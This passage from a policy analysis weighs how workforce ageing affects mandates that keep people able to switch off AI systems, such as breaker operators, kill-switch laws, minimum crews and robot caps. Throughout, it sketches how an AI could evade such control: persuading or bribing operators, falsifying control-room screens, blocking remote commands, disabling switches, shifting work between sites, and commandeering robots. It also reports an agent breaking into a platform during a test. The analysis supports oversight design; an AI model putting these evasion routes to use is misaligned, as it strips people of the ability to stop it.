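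Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) also tested deception. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, people took an online quiz while either another person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards right or wrong answers. The human persuaders could earn bonuses for succeeding. When the goal was to mislead, the AI reduced quiz takers' accuracy by about 15 percentage points, compared with about 8 for the human persuaders. Quiz takers also had money at stake, but an operator risking prison would have much more to lose.

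The largest of these studies is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 models about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it as much as 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions increased persuasiveness by as much as 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the individual made less difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

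If a general argument works nearly as well as a personal one, an AI could send much the same message to every operator a mandate requires, and they would be more likely to fail together.

These studies are good evidence that AI can change many people's minds at once, but they are a poor guide to how many operators would give in, and none provides a value to replace the invented 10 per cent. They measured opinions and quiz answers after short conversations, and changing someone's view of a tax policy is much easier than getting them to betray the job they trained for. Operators would also know that an AI might try to manipulate them. But an AI could have months to work on them instead of minutes, and it could combine argument with money or threats. The models in these studies are also much weaker than those available in late 2026.

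### Operators who see only what the software shows them

An AI may not have to persuade anyone. Lee wrote in Understanding AI that some people recruited to a killer-robot factory would report it to the government. One reader replied that an AI would not need loyal conspirators, because it could take over systems whose instructions millions of people already follow. Lee called the reader's examples good but could not see how an AI could use rerouted traffic and swarms of small drones to take control of the world.

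Both could be right, because they were thinking of different kinds of work. A secret weapons factory looks strange to the people inside it, but packing a box, replacing a server or driving a lorry to a new address looks like ordinary work, even if an AI has chosen the task for a harmful purpose. Each worker sees one step, and the pattern may be visible only to someone who can see thousands of steps. Another reader described how easy it already is to earn money online and pay people to do things in cities one never visits.

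The operator at a breaker is in an even weaker position than the packer, who at least handles the goods. The operator's normal job is to leave the breaker closed, so if the screens show nothing unusual, an operator who does the job properly will do nothing, and the AI succeeds without bribing or threatening anyone.

More operators would not solve this problem if they all relied on the same screens. Let s be the chance that a sign of trouble reaches the control room, a the chance that an operator who sees it opens the breaker, and k the number of operators on shift. Then

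chance that someone cuts the power = s × (1 − (1 − a)ᵏ).

If s is 20 per cent and a is 90 per cent, one operator would cut the power 18 per cent of the time and two would do so 19.8 per cent of the time. Adding more operators could never raise the figure above 20 per cent. A second source of information would help far more than a third operator. If a separate channel had its own 50 per cent chance of carrying a warning, the two operators would cut the power about 59 per cent of the time. The channel could be a telephone line to investigators who watch the AI system by other means, but it would help only if the AI could not control what they saw or imitate their voices.

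## Whether a shrinking workforce could fill the posts

An ageing country will have fewer people of working age to fill the operator posts a mandate adds. Recruitment also depends on how many of them can qualify, will move to the site and will work nights.

### How fast workforces are shrinking

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, bases its workforce figures on the middle scenario of the 2024 *World Population Prospects*, which the United Nations still lists as its main population projection. From that scenario, Bassanini, Farchy and colleagues (2025) calculate that the number of people aged 20 to 64 in OECD countries will fall by 8 per cent between 2023 and 2060. They project falls of more than 30 per cent in a quarter of those countries and 46 per cent in South Korea. They also expect a very steep fall in China, which isn't an OECD member.

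Japan had 73.7 million people of working age in 2024, down from 87.3 million at the 1995 peak, according to the OECD (2025), which expects a 31 per cent fall between 2023 and 2060. The OECD forecasts a 23 per cent fall for Germany by 2060, according to The International's *Austria’s Workforce to Shrink by 24% by 2060*.

The problem is smaller in the United States. The OECD expects the country to have 45 people over 64 for every 100 of working age in 2060, up from 30 in 2023 but below the OECD average of 53. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Global Older Adult Population Projected to Nearly Double by 2060* (2026) ranks it only 48th oldest of 227 countries. This matters for a narrow mandate because many of the largest AI data centres are in the United States.

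These projections should be fairly reliable for the next 20 years, since everyone who will turn 20 by the mid-2040s has already been born. Migration could change them, but Bassanini and colleagues doubt that it will do much unless it rises well above past levels. Countries can also get more work from their existing populations. Japan raised its employment rate among 55- to 64-year-olds by 10.5 percentage points in ten years, to 79.2 per cent, which leaves less room for further increases. OECD (2025) reports that men in Korea already retire 3.4 years later than the normal retirement age, and women 5.4 years later.

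### The same posts in a smaller workforce

A site needs the same number of people at its breakers whether the country has 70 million workers or 50 million. So as the workforce shrinks, the same crew becomes a larger share of it:

new share = old share × (1 + growth in posts) ÷ (1 − fall in the labour force).

If the labour force fell by 20 per cent and the number of posts stayed the same, the 10,000-worker mandate for breakers would rise from 0.006 to 0.007 per cent of American workers, and the five-million-worker mandate for whole crews would rise from 2.9 to 3.7 per cent. The next table starts from the same American shares and applies each projected fall in the working-age population, assuming the labour force shrinks at the same rate.

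| Where | Fall by 2060 | Year it passes 20%, at a steady rate | Share for the breaker mandate in 2060 | Share for whole crews in 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD average | 8% | After 2100 | 0.006% | 3.2% |
| Germany | 23% | 2055 | 0.008% | 3.8% |
| Japan | 31% | 2045 | 0.009% | 4.3% |
| South Korea | 46% | 2036 | 0.011% | 5.4% |

Ageing alone would never make the breaker mandate's staff a large share of the workforce. Jones, in *Addressing demographic headwinds in Japan*, calculates that on present trends Japanese employment would fall by 52 per cent by 2100, which would only about double the share. Doubling the number of data centres would also double the share, and could happen within a few years. Even in Korea, 37 years of ageing would raise the share by less than that.

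Most of the burden of staffing whole crews would be there from the start. Ageing would make the loss of those workers to other employers harder to absorb, but would add little to the loss itself. If an American-sized labour force fell from 170 million to 136 million, employers would lose 34 million workers with or without a mandate. With five million people in reserved posts, the workforce left for everything else would fall from 165 million to 131 million, or by 20.6 per cent instead of 20.

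Bassanini and colleagues estimate that by 2060 ageing will leave GDP per person in OECD countries 14 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. If the mandated workers would have been as productive as the average worker in other jobs, reserving 3 per cent of the workforce would reduce output by about 3 per cent, roughly a fifth of the loss from ageing. A government already struggling with that loss would notice the further reduction. It would also need more nurses and carers for its older citizens, who would have to come from the same workforce.

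### New recruits every year

People leave jobs, so a mandate needs a steady supply of recruits. If 6 per cent of operators leave each year, a workforce of 10,000 needs 600 replacements a year, and a workforce of five million needs 300,000.

One way to judge those numbers is to compare them with the number of people who start work each year. If careers last 40 years on average, a labour force of 170 million needs about 4.25 million new entrants a year to stay the same size.

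| Mandated workers | Recruits a year | Share of all new entrants | Share if entrants fell by two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 600 | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| 150,000 | 9,000 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 5 million | 300,000 | 7% | 21% |

The shares of entrants are 2.4 times the shares of the labour force because 6 per cent of operators leave each year in this example, while a 40-year career implies that only 2.5 per cent of all workers do. Faster turnover would raise the shares of entrants further. At the 9 per cent that American air traffic control loses each year, a workforce of five million would need 450,000 recruits a year to replace those who left.

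The last column is an extreme case, but Korea may be heading for it. Korean women were having about 0.7 children each in 2023, and a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. At 0.7, each generation is about a third the size of the one before. Children born now will look for work in the 2040s, so employers will run short of new workers long before the whole labour force has shrunk by two thirds. They could hire people in mid-career instead, but those people's current employers would then lose them.

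Even in the extreme case, the breaker mandate would require only one new worker in 2,400. That small share does not guarantee that the posts would be easy to fill.

### A small occupation that stayed short

Posts that need only a small share of the labour force can still be hard to fill. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants 12,563 air traffic controllers, about 0.007 per cent of the labour force, and has not been able to hire that many. The breaker mandate would need the same share after a 20 per cent decline in population.

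GAO's *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025) counts 13,164 controllers in 2025, including trainees at control towers and radar centres. That was 6 per cent fewer than in 2015, although flights had risen by about 10 per cent by 2024. The American labour force was growing at the time, so population decline can't have caused the fall in controllers.

Trainees can do only part of the work. The FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* reports about 11,000 fully certified controllers in April 2026, 12 per cent short of the target. The target a year earlier was 14,633, according to AIN's *FAA Cuts 2,000 from Certified Controller Goal in 2026 Hiring Plan* (2026), and against that figure the shortfall would be about twice as large. The FAA lowered the target after revising its estimate of how much of a controller's time goes to training, leave and other duties. According to the magazine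 Flying, the controllers' union had no say in the new plan and thinks it relies on faulty research.

Whoever is right, the change sets an awkward precedent for a mandate. A government that couldn't fill its reserved posts might decide that each site needs fewer people, without repealing the mandate.

Air traffic control posts are hard to fill despite good pay and many applicants, because only about 2 per cent of applicants qualify and finish training. *One of the highest-stress occupations* (John, 2026) reports that the median controller earned $148,080 in May 2025. A vacancy notice for beginners attracts about 18,500 applications on average.

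National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025), a study by a body that advises the US government on science, follows the 12,859 people without controller experience who applied in the 2024 financial year:

- 8,625 met the basic requirements and could take the aptitude test.
- 5,329 took it.
- 2,184 scored well enough for a provisional offer.
- About half of such candidates typically pass the medical and security checks, which can take two years.

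Many of those who get through then drop out. GAO found that 43 per cent of beginners who started at the FAA's training academy between 2017 and 2022 were no longer controllers or trainees by 2024. The National Academies expect 65 to 75 per cent of all recruits to qualify, including those who have already worked as controllers elsewhere. Recruits take an average of 4.8 years to go from provisional offer to full certification at the centres that handle cruising aircraft, and 5.5 years at the largest airport facilities.

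Because the process takes so long, any interruption leaves a gap for years. Budget cuts froze hiring in 2013, a government shutdown stopped hiring and training for 35 days in 2018 and 2019, and the pandemic closed the academy for four months. Between 2013 and 2023, the FAA hired only about two-thirds of the controllers its staffing model required. Another shutdown in late 2025 pushed out hundreds of trainees, according to the Washington Examiner's *Shutdown wiped out hundreds of FAA controller trainees, compounding staffing woes* (2026).

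The FAA has since hired at a record rate, taking on 2,235 trainees in the 2026 financial year. It plans to hire 6,900 people in the three years to 2028, but expects this to add only about 620 certified controllers by then. Retirement, promotion and failed training will offset much of the intake, and many of the other recruits will still be in training. That would leave the certified workforce 10 per cent below the new target.

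### Which of these problems a mandate would share

Whether this would happen to breaker operators, and how much, would depend on the qualifications a law required. Controllers have to keep track of the positions of many aircraft and make quick decisions about them. Someone who only had to open a breaker in an emergency might need a few weeks of training.

The number of applicants needed depends heavily on how selective the posts are. If only 2 per cent of applicants succeeded, as in air traffic control, the breaker mandate would need 30,000 applicants a year to find its 600 recruits. The five-million-worker mandate would need 15 million, more than three times as many people as start work in America each year. If half of applicants succeeded, the larger mandate would need 600,000. Lowering the success rate from 50 to 2 per cent therefore multiplies the applicants needed by 25, whereas a 20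 per cent fall in population raises the share of people who must apply by only a quarter.

A low standard would weaken the mandate, though, because its purpose is to fill these posts with people an AI can't easily fool or bribe. Screening for that would need the sort of security checks and psychological tests that slow down hiring at the FAA. GAO reports that in August 2024 nearly half of the 2,600 candidates then in the FAA's hiring process were waiting on a further psychological evaluation.

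The FAA says training capacity is the main limit on the number of air traffic controllers. Nearly all its academy's instructors are former controllers who have reached the mandatory retirement age of 56, and too few of them want to teach. A new kind of post would have no retired operators to recruit as instructors. It would also need many trainees at all times. At the FAA's ratio of about 4,000 trainees to 11,000 certified controllers, 10,000 operators would require about 3,600 trainees.

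Air traffic controllers are also unevenly distributed, with too many at some facilities and too few at others. In September 2025, the FAA had 17 certified controllers at the airport in Reading, Pennsylvania, against a target of 11, while the radar facility serving Seattle had 30 against a target of 50. The National Academies found that about 30 per cent of facilities were more than a tenth below their targets and another 30 per cent were more than a tenth above. Of the 218 controllers a year who transferred out of overstaffed facilities, only 45 went to understaffed ones. FAA officials told GAO that trainees sent to places where they have no friends or family may struggle and leave.

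Data centres would have the same difficulty where builders chose a site for its electricity supply rather than for the nearby town. Having 10,000 qualified operators nationwide would not help a site in west Texas if most of them lived near Washington and wouldn't move.

Vacancies are harder to cover when shifts run round the clock, especially in a small crew. If two of a site's ten operators left, the other eight would each have to work 42 hours a week, a quarter more than before, with less chance of a holiday. John reports that the absence of eight of Sydney Airport's 49 controllers in September 2026 delayed about a third of inbound flights one morning. Covering for missing staff can also lead more people to resign. American controllers' overtime rose from 1.7 per cent of hours in 2013 to 7.3 per cent in 2025, and the FAA blames chronic overtime for fatigue, burnout and resignations.

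Poor scheduling may explain some of the American shortage of air traffic controllers. Controllers spent about four hours of each eight-hour shift directing aircraft in 2025, down from 4.7 in 2008, and local managers still draw up rosters by hand. The FAA thinks it could meet its targets with its current staff if they spent five hours per shift directing aircraft. A shortage also doesn't have to severely disrupt a service. Canada still lacked controllers in November 2026, but the resulting delays had fallen drastically, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Air traffic controller shortage persists* (2026).

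Unlike the FAA, which wants its posts filled, a data centre owner who would prefer to automate might have a reason to recruit slowly under a mandate, then cite the vacancies as proof that the rule is unworkable. When the FAA is short of staff, it has to reduce flights or impose overtime. The owner would face a similar choice between switching off servers and exhausting the operators, but would probably ask the government for an exemption first.

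### If AI leaves people without work

The demographic objection assumes that labour will stay scarce, but advanced AI could make it abundant. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes an extreme version of this, in a scenario where the United States and China agree to slow AI development. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario. In it, only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, and a citizens' dividend supports everyone else. The plan is a policy proposal, not a forecast, and the team gives something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

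If the 8 per cent refers to the whole population, about 27 million Americans would still be working. Five million mandated workers would then be 18 per cent of everyone with a job, compared with 2.9 per cent. But a mandate's share of employment is a poor measure of its burden when most people are not employed. The posts would be far easier to fill, because more than 140 million people from today's labour force would be out of work.

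The timing also supports this reply. If Japan's working-age population shrinks at a steady rate, it will be about 12 per cent below its 2023 level in 2036. In the scenario, most American jobs are gone by then. Job losses on that scale have not happened yet, and in May 2025 unemployment was only 2.5 per cent in Japan and 2.7 per cent in Korea, so neither country had many idle workers.

A much milder disruption would free enough workers to staff a small mandate. If AI displaced 1 per cent of American workers, or 1.7 million people, one in 170 of them could fill all the posts at the breakers. A mandate for 150,000 workers would need one in 11. A mandate for five million would need about three times as many people as had lost their jobs.

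Many displaced office workers could learn to watch a breaker, but they would find it harder to qualify for anything like air traffic control, which doesn't accept beginners over 30. If only 2 per cent of the 140 million jobless people in Plan A could meet a comparable standard, that would be 2.8 million people, plenty for the smaller mandates but too few to staff five million posts. Older people also retrain less often. In Japan, 29 per cent of workers aged 55 to 65 take part in training, and among people who use AI at work, those over 50 are less likely than younger colleagues to take company courses on it.

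It is harder to say whether they would want the posts. American power operators and dispatchers earn about twice the national median, which should attract people who have lost office jobs. But 14 per cent of beginners who had passed every FAA check and received a final offer turned it down. Officials and industry groups partly blamed the long wait, during which some people had found other work or become unable to move at short notice. A generous dividend would make night shifts in a remote town even less appealing. But a job protecting people from an AI takeover might appeal to those who missed having something useful to do.

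More applicants would help only where applicants are scarce. The FAA already turns most of its applicants away, so a million more would not get it many more controllers until it had the instructors to teach them. Laid-off accountants could fill posts that need three weeks' training, but they could not quickly staff a nuclear control room.

By the time a broad mandate takes many extra workers from the rest of the economy, machines will be able to run a power plant, repair its pumps and restring its lines. They could probably do many other jobs too, which would release workers just as the mandate began to need them. Some of those workers would be electricians and plant operators, who would need little retraining.

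The objection holds only if machines can replace the mandated workers but cannot relieve the shortage elsewhere. This could be true for a while, since software might be able to direct the flow of electricity years before any robot can care for a frail 90-year-old. But the jobs it would take over first are in grid control rooms, which employ few people. A broad mandate would require millions of extra workers only after robots could do a wide range of physical work.

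### Shortage as a reason to automate

Ageing could still undermine a mandate by making employers more eager to automate. When workers are scarce, wages rise, which can make a machine worth buying when it wasn't before. The Korea Economic Institute argues that fertility incentives and short-term immigration have brought Korea no lasting relief, and that the country should use technology to adapt its workforce. Bassanini and colleagues think AI might revive productivity growth, but perhaps not enough to make up for the workers lost to ageing.

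How much the pressure grows depends on how the cost of the posts compares with the site's other costs. At the median American wage for power operators, ten people at a data centre's breakers would cost about $1.05 million a year. The average site that Epoch AI tracks can draw about 206 MW including cooling, so at an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour its electricity would cost up to $90 million a year. If a labour shortage raised the operators' wages by a quarter, the increase would equal 0.3 per cent of that bill. Rising wages would therefore give an owner little reason to oppose the rule, though the owner might dislike it for other reasons, such as the risk that someone opens the breaker by mistake.

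But paying a whole crew the median American wage would cost $5 million a year at each site. That would be a huge new expense for a small substation, and each wage increase would give the owner another reason to complain.

Automation elsewhere in the economy can also offset the decline in workers. Japan's working-age population is projected to shrink by about 1 per cent a year. If machines raised output per worker by 1 per cent a year in the rest of the economy, total output would hold steady while people kept the reserved posts. An ageing country could automate its warehouses, offices and farms and still keep people at its breakers as a precaution. The two policies conflict only if the mandate covers so much of the economy that too little remains to automate.

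A long staffing shortage can create political pressure, as it has in air traffic control. Delta's chief executive told Fortune in April 2026 that the biggest opportunity for AI in aviation was in air traffic control. The FAA is buying software to reduce controllers' workload and has lowered its staffing target. But it has so far not automated the job of keeping aircraft separated, even after more than a decade of understaffed facilities and rising overtime.

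## Which designs of mandate make the objection weak or strong

A law meant to keep AI under human control need not require thousands of highly trained people on duty, which is what makes air traffic control hard to staff. It could require owners to be able to switch a system off, without specifying who would do it, or it could limit the number of robots and reserve no jobs for people. Legislators, regulators and researchers have written versions of several such rules, which would need anywhere from no workers to several million.

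### An off switch with nobody assigned to it

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require large AI developers to keep the technical ability to stop their systems from processing requests, cut off users and shut the systems down. It would cover systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices, if the company offered them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime or face fines of up to $20 million a day.

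The bill reserves no posts. If 20 companies each kept two people ready day and night to carry out an order, they would need about 200 workers in total, at five workers per post. No plausible fall in population would make those posts hard to fill.

Such a law would stop an AI from using its developer's servers, provided the switch still worked. The bill counts sabotage of a shutdown instruction as an incident that can justify an order, but ordering a company to use a switch that the AI has already disabled would achieve nothing. The department could probably order the company to cut the power instead, since the bill allows any proportionate action. But the bill would not require anyone to be at the breaker or know how to open it. The company also could not switch off a stolen copy running on somebody else's machines.

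The government has already cut off users' access to two frontier models without stationing workers anywhere. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The suspension worked because Anthropic cooperated and the models did not resist.

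The bill's definitions leave gaps too. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a structured test, and the bill excludes incidents during such tests. The article adds that the breach involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers only companies that offer their systems to others. A regulator might reply that the agent was no longer in a controlled test once it escaped. Read literally, the revenue threshold would also exempt a new system until the year after it earned $500 million, though the department could change that when it updated the definitions.

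In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Its main sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January, when it would lapse and need to be reintroduced. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that a Republican senator planned a similar measure, and that senators in both parties expected no AI bill to advance. A shortage of workers is not holding the bill up, and public support looks strong, with 86 per cent of voters favouring guaranteed shutdown in a poll cited by the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

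*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and build their new data centres within reach of each other's military. China would build its centres in Canada, and America would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own computers rather than let the other capture them, an arrangement called "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". This would require soldiers and demolition charges rather than a large civilian workforce, so ageing would hardly affect it. But it is mainly a threat against governments that break the deal, and an AI that gained influence quietly in both countries might give neither government a reason to act.

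### Taking a plant back from software

People can much more easily consider switching off an AI that runs a city's water supply if they can run the supply without it. A duty to return infrastructure to human control therefore keeps an AI from being too essential to switch off.

Montana came close to passing such a mandate. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) mainly protected people's freedom to own and use computers. But it would also have required anyone who let AI control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". They would have had to prepare a plan for running the facility without AI, and to review and test the plan every year.

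Montana legislators removed the shutdown requirement before the governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The current law, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only a reasonable risk management policy, which the owner may write after the AI is in control. A plan prepared under federal requirements also satisfies the law. An owner could therefore comply without employing anyone who can run the plant.

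The number of workers the original duty would have needed depends on what counts as a reasonable time. People would have to be on site if they had to take over within minutes, but could be on call if they had a day.

Suppose that a national version covered 10,000 facilities and that running each one by hand took three people at a time. Keeping that up for weeks would take about 15 people per facility, or 148,000 in all, as many as a permanent crew. But if they only practised ten days a year, out of about 222 working days, then

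full-time equivalents = people on the roster × days of practice ÷ working days in a year,

which comes to about 6,700. The country would need just as many trained people, but would lose less than a twentieth of their labour.

Montana's definition of critical infrastructure has 22 categories, including power plants, water systems, phone networks and large factories, so a similar national law could easily cover 50,000 sites. It would then need 741,000 trained people, whose time on this duty would add up to the work of 33,000 full-time workers. An ageing population is a modest threat to such a duty. The hours would be easy to find, but it would be hard to find enough people living near each plant, particularly once the plant is automated and has few other jobs.

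### Minimum crews, and the reactors that may not have them

A minimum-crew mandate puts people at the controls before anything goes wrong. It keeps an AI from having unsupervised control as long as the crew can actually override the software.

The demographic objection is weak against a mandate to staff the main control rooms, because this would not take many people. American reactors need 1,300 to 2,000 workers to fill their legal minimum crews. The country may have between 215 and 860 grid control rooms, and filling two posts in each would take another 2,100 to 8,500 people, at about five workers per post. Filling two posts at the breakers of each of 1,000 large data centres would take 10,000. The total is between 13,000 and 21,000, or about 0.01 per cent of the American labour force, and many of those people already do the work. Training could still be a bottleneck, as it is for air traffic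 controllers.

A more immediate threat is that engineers design plants that need fewer people. Under the older reactor rules, a single running reactor needs four licensed people on shift, whatever its size. A 50 MW reactor would need 20 times as many operators per megawatt as a 1,000 MW one, which gives companies that want to build small reactors a reason to ask for a different staffing rule.

Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, sorts plants into two classes. Under its *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements*, a plant is a "self-reliant-mitigation facility" if the NRC finds that its design meets certain criteria, and an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility" otherwise. Interaction-dependent facilities keep the familiar grades of operator and senior operator. At self-reliant facilities, a single grade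 of "generally licensed" operator both handles the controls and directs other operators.

Part 53 keeps human operators but makes the licence depend on the design of the plant. It also defines load following as a plant automatically changing its output in response to outside signals. A mandate built on such rules would need to specify who may send those signals. Otherwise a licensed person could sit at the controls while software elsewhere set the reactor's output.

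The rules may loosen further. NRC's *Advanced Reactor Operator Licensing* (2026), a short set of slides from February, lists alternatives to the current minimum staffing requirements and "remote and autonomous operations" among the issues the regulator expects advanced reactors to raise. The slides don't approve either, but they suggest that new technology could shrink minimum crews well before a shortage of operators made it necessary.

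### One crew for many sites

Remote operation would let one crew look after several plants. Under the older rules, twenty small reactors on separate sites would need about 395 workers to keep 80 people on shift, while a central control room with eight posts would need 40 workers in total.

The saving is as large for other kinds of site. If each crew of three served ten sites instead of one, covering 10,000 sites would take 15,000 workers rather than 148,000. Even staffing 50,000 sites with whole crews would take only about 100,000 workers if each crew served 50 sites. Workforce decline is a weak objection to a mandate that requires any of these numbers of workers.

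But a pooled crew denies an AI much less. People in a remote control room send their commands over a network, and a capable AI might block the commands or feed the crew false readings. To be sure of stopping a site, someone would have to go there. If one team visits k sites in turn, with t hours of travel and w hours of work at each, then

time until the last site is off = k × (t + w).

A team that spends an hour driving to each site and half an hour switching it off would need 15 hours for ten sites and 75 hours for 50. An AI could use that time to move its work to the sites still running.

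Companies plan pools for ordinary breakdowns, which rarely happen at every site on the same day. A hostile AI would have good reason to act at all the sites at once. With a pool of ten sites, the company could call in all 15 people on the roster and send at least one to each site. This would cut the time to an hour and a half if they lived nearby and their phones still worked. With a pool of 50 sites, the company could not do this.

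Breakers that open automatically when they lose contact with the crew would deal with some of this, because cutting the network would then also cut the power. They would be a reasonable precaution at a data centre that can tolerate an occasional false alarm, but dangerous at a power station that supplies a hospital.

### Whole crews, while robots are still expensive

The demographic objection is strongest against a mandate for whole crews at 50,000 sites, which would need five million workers. How soon the objection would start to matter depends on when employers would prefer machines to workers, and one recent estimate puts that a long way off.

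Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that today's robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. They are cheaper than people for only 0.3 per cent of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 per cent. General repair work, which is very important to the case for a broad mandate, is among the jobs where robots can do the smallest share of the work.

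If the 10 per cent applied equally to jobs in a whole-crew mandate, then four decades from now about 500,000 of the five million workers would be in their posts only because of the law. Japan's equivalent would be about 200,000 of two million, or 0.4 per cent of the smaller labour force projected for 2060. That share is noticeable, but far below the 4.3 per cent that the full mandate would represent.

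A sceptic could fairly doubt the 40 years, because past prices come from decades in which robots had poor software and few buyers. If demand took off and humanoid production grew as fast as Denain and Rivière think plausible, most of the five million could become extra workers within a decade. The objection to whole crews is therefore weak while robots remain expensive but becomes strong once they are cheap, and estimates of when that will happen differ by decades.

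Requiring whole crews also provides less protection than the number of workers suggests. Crews are supposed to be better than two people at a breaker because an AI cannot replace them. But the mandate would only reserve certain jobs for people, without limiting the use of robots elsewhere, and an ageing country that kept people in its power stations would probably want robots in its warehouses and nursing homes. If those were general-purpose machines, an AI that had seized control could send them to the power stations. Their lack of experience, and plants not adapted for them, would delay the AI for a while. Still, reserving five million jobs for people would not make an AI depend on them in a country with 50 million capable robots.

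### A limit on robots

Capping the number of robots addresses that problem directly, because it leaves an AI without spare robot labor anywhere in the economy. It also lets employers decide where people work, and it doesn't require a law that lists power stations or counts jobs.

The best-known proposal is in *AI 2040*, the full Plan A scenario, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The countries in the deal limit growth in robot and computer production to a factor of four a year and confine AI-run industry to special zones that inspectors can monitor. By 2032 the United States caps robots at 80 million, and a permit for one costs roughly $200,000. This remains a proposal, and even in the scenario the governments do not reach their deal until 2029.

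A cap that size would slow the economy's growth but would not keep AI dependent on people. If each robot did the work of three people by working every shift, 80 million robots could do the work of 240 million people, considerably more than the American labour force. The growth limit is also loose. Humanoid production was doubling every six months in 2025, or quadrupling every year. At that rate, it could grow from 16,000 in 2025 to ten million a year in under five years without breaking the limit.

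The permit price would not protect many jobs either. A robot that lasted five years and did three people's work would replace 15 years of human labour, so a $200,000 permit would add about $13,000 to the cost of replacing each year of labour. The median American worker earns $50,980 a year. The permit would have to cost about $765,000 to make people the cheaper choice by itself.

Plan A aims to buy time for safety research and spread the gains, not to preserve employment, so none of this is a failure on its own terms. Rodriguez and Cox describe an economy that is still growing by about 85 per cent a year in 2032–33 and whose proceeds fund the citizens' dividend.

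A cap intended as a chokepoint would have to be far tighter. If AI depends on the labour of 30 million people, ten million robots working every shift could replace them, so the world's stock of capable robots would have to stay well below ten million. Such a cap would limit ageing countries' ability to fill labour shortages more directly than reserving any post for humans would. With 5 per cent of the world's robots, Japan would have at most 500,000, doing the work of 1.5 million people, against a projected shortage of 11 million. Even if software could fill half of that shortage, Japan would still lack four million workers, twice as many as a whole-crew mandate would take.

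Governments would also have to agree on how to divide the permits and what counts as a robot. A cap that counted robot vacuum cleaners would be useless. Exempting machines that do a single simple job could give ageing countries some relief, but the exemption wouldn't cover care robots, which need hands dexterous enough to repair a pump as well.

Robots are expensive, so a tight cap would cost employers little today, but it would cost them much more at about the time it started to matter.

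| Design | What it denies an AI | Workers needed in the United States | Threat from workforce decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to be able to shut AI down | Its developer's servers, if the switch works | 0–200 | None |
| Duty to return infrastructure to human control | The protection of being indispensable | 148,000 trained, taking the time of 6,700 | Slight, mostly in remote places |
| Minimum crew in each main control room | Unattended power | 13,000–21,000 | Slight, if training keeps up |
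| One crew for several sites | Some unattended power, after a delay | 15,000–100,000 | Slight |
| Whole crews everywhere | Machines already installed and practised at those sites | 5 million | Strong once robots are cheap |
| Loose robot cap, as in Plan A | Very rapid growth | No reserved posts | None |
| Tight robot cap | Enough hands to replace people | No reserved posts, but millions of jobs that robots can't take | Strong once robots are cheap |

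### Clauses that move the headcount

Small changes in a mandate's wording can greatly change how many workers it requires. The next table starts with a mandate covering 10,000 sites, each with its own three posts staffed day and night, and changes one clause at a time.

| Change to the rule | Workers |
|---|---|
| None | 148,000 |
| Cover only the 1,000 largest sites | 15,000 |
| Let one crew serve ten sites | 15,000 |
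| Let people be on call, with ten days' practice a year | 6,700 (full-time equivalent) |
| Require 20 people in place of machines, not three beside them | 988,000 |
| Require skills that take as long to learn as air traffic control | 202,000, including trainees |

Whether people work beside machines or instead of them affects the workers' power over a plant as well as how many are needed. Three people who supervise the plant's software have a veto and need only enough skill to use it. If 20 people do the work themselves, the plant depends on them, at least until somebody brings in robots. A legislature that wants only the veto would waste workers by paying for 20.

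The skill requirement raises the headcount by about a third, the smallest effect of any change in the table, but it determines how hard the workers are to find. Most of the labour force could fill posts that require only reliability and three weeks' training, whereas very few applicants qualify as air traffic controllers.

A size threshold determines how many sites need workers, and owners will respond to it. If a law required posts only at data centres above 100 MW, a company that wanted 1,000 MW could build 11 sites of 91 MW and post nobody. A staffing law could prevent this by covering every site belonging to any company whose total computing passed the threshold, much as the AI Kill Switch Act adds up the revenue of a company and its affiliates. The company would then need about 110 workers for 11 small sites but only ten if it put everything in a single building. That would give owners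 a reason to build large, conspicuous sites, which are the easiest to watch.

### Losing practice and losing access

On-call duty and pooling both reduce the number of workers a mandate requires. However, people on call may forget how to do the job, and a pooled crew may get plenty of practice but be 80 kilometres away when it is needed.

Sitting in a control room does not guarantee practice either. If people at a well-automated plant have to take over by hand once every five years, an operator who is on duty for about a fifth of the week's hours would be present for a takeover once every 25 years on average. Many would retire having done it once or never. An operator in a pool that covered 50 such plants would deal with two a year.

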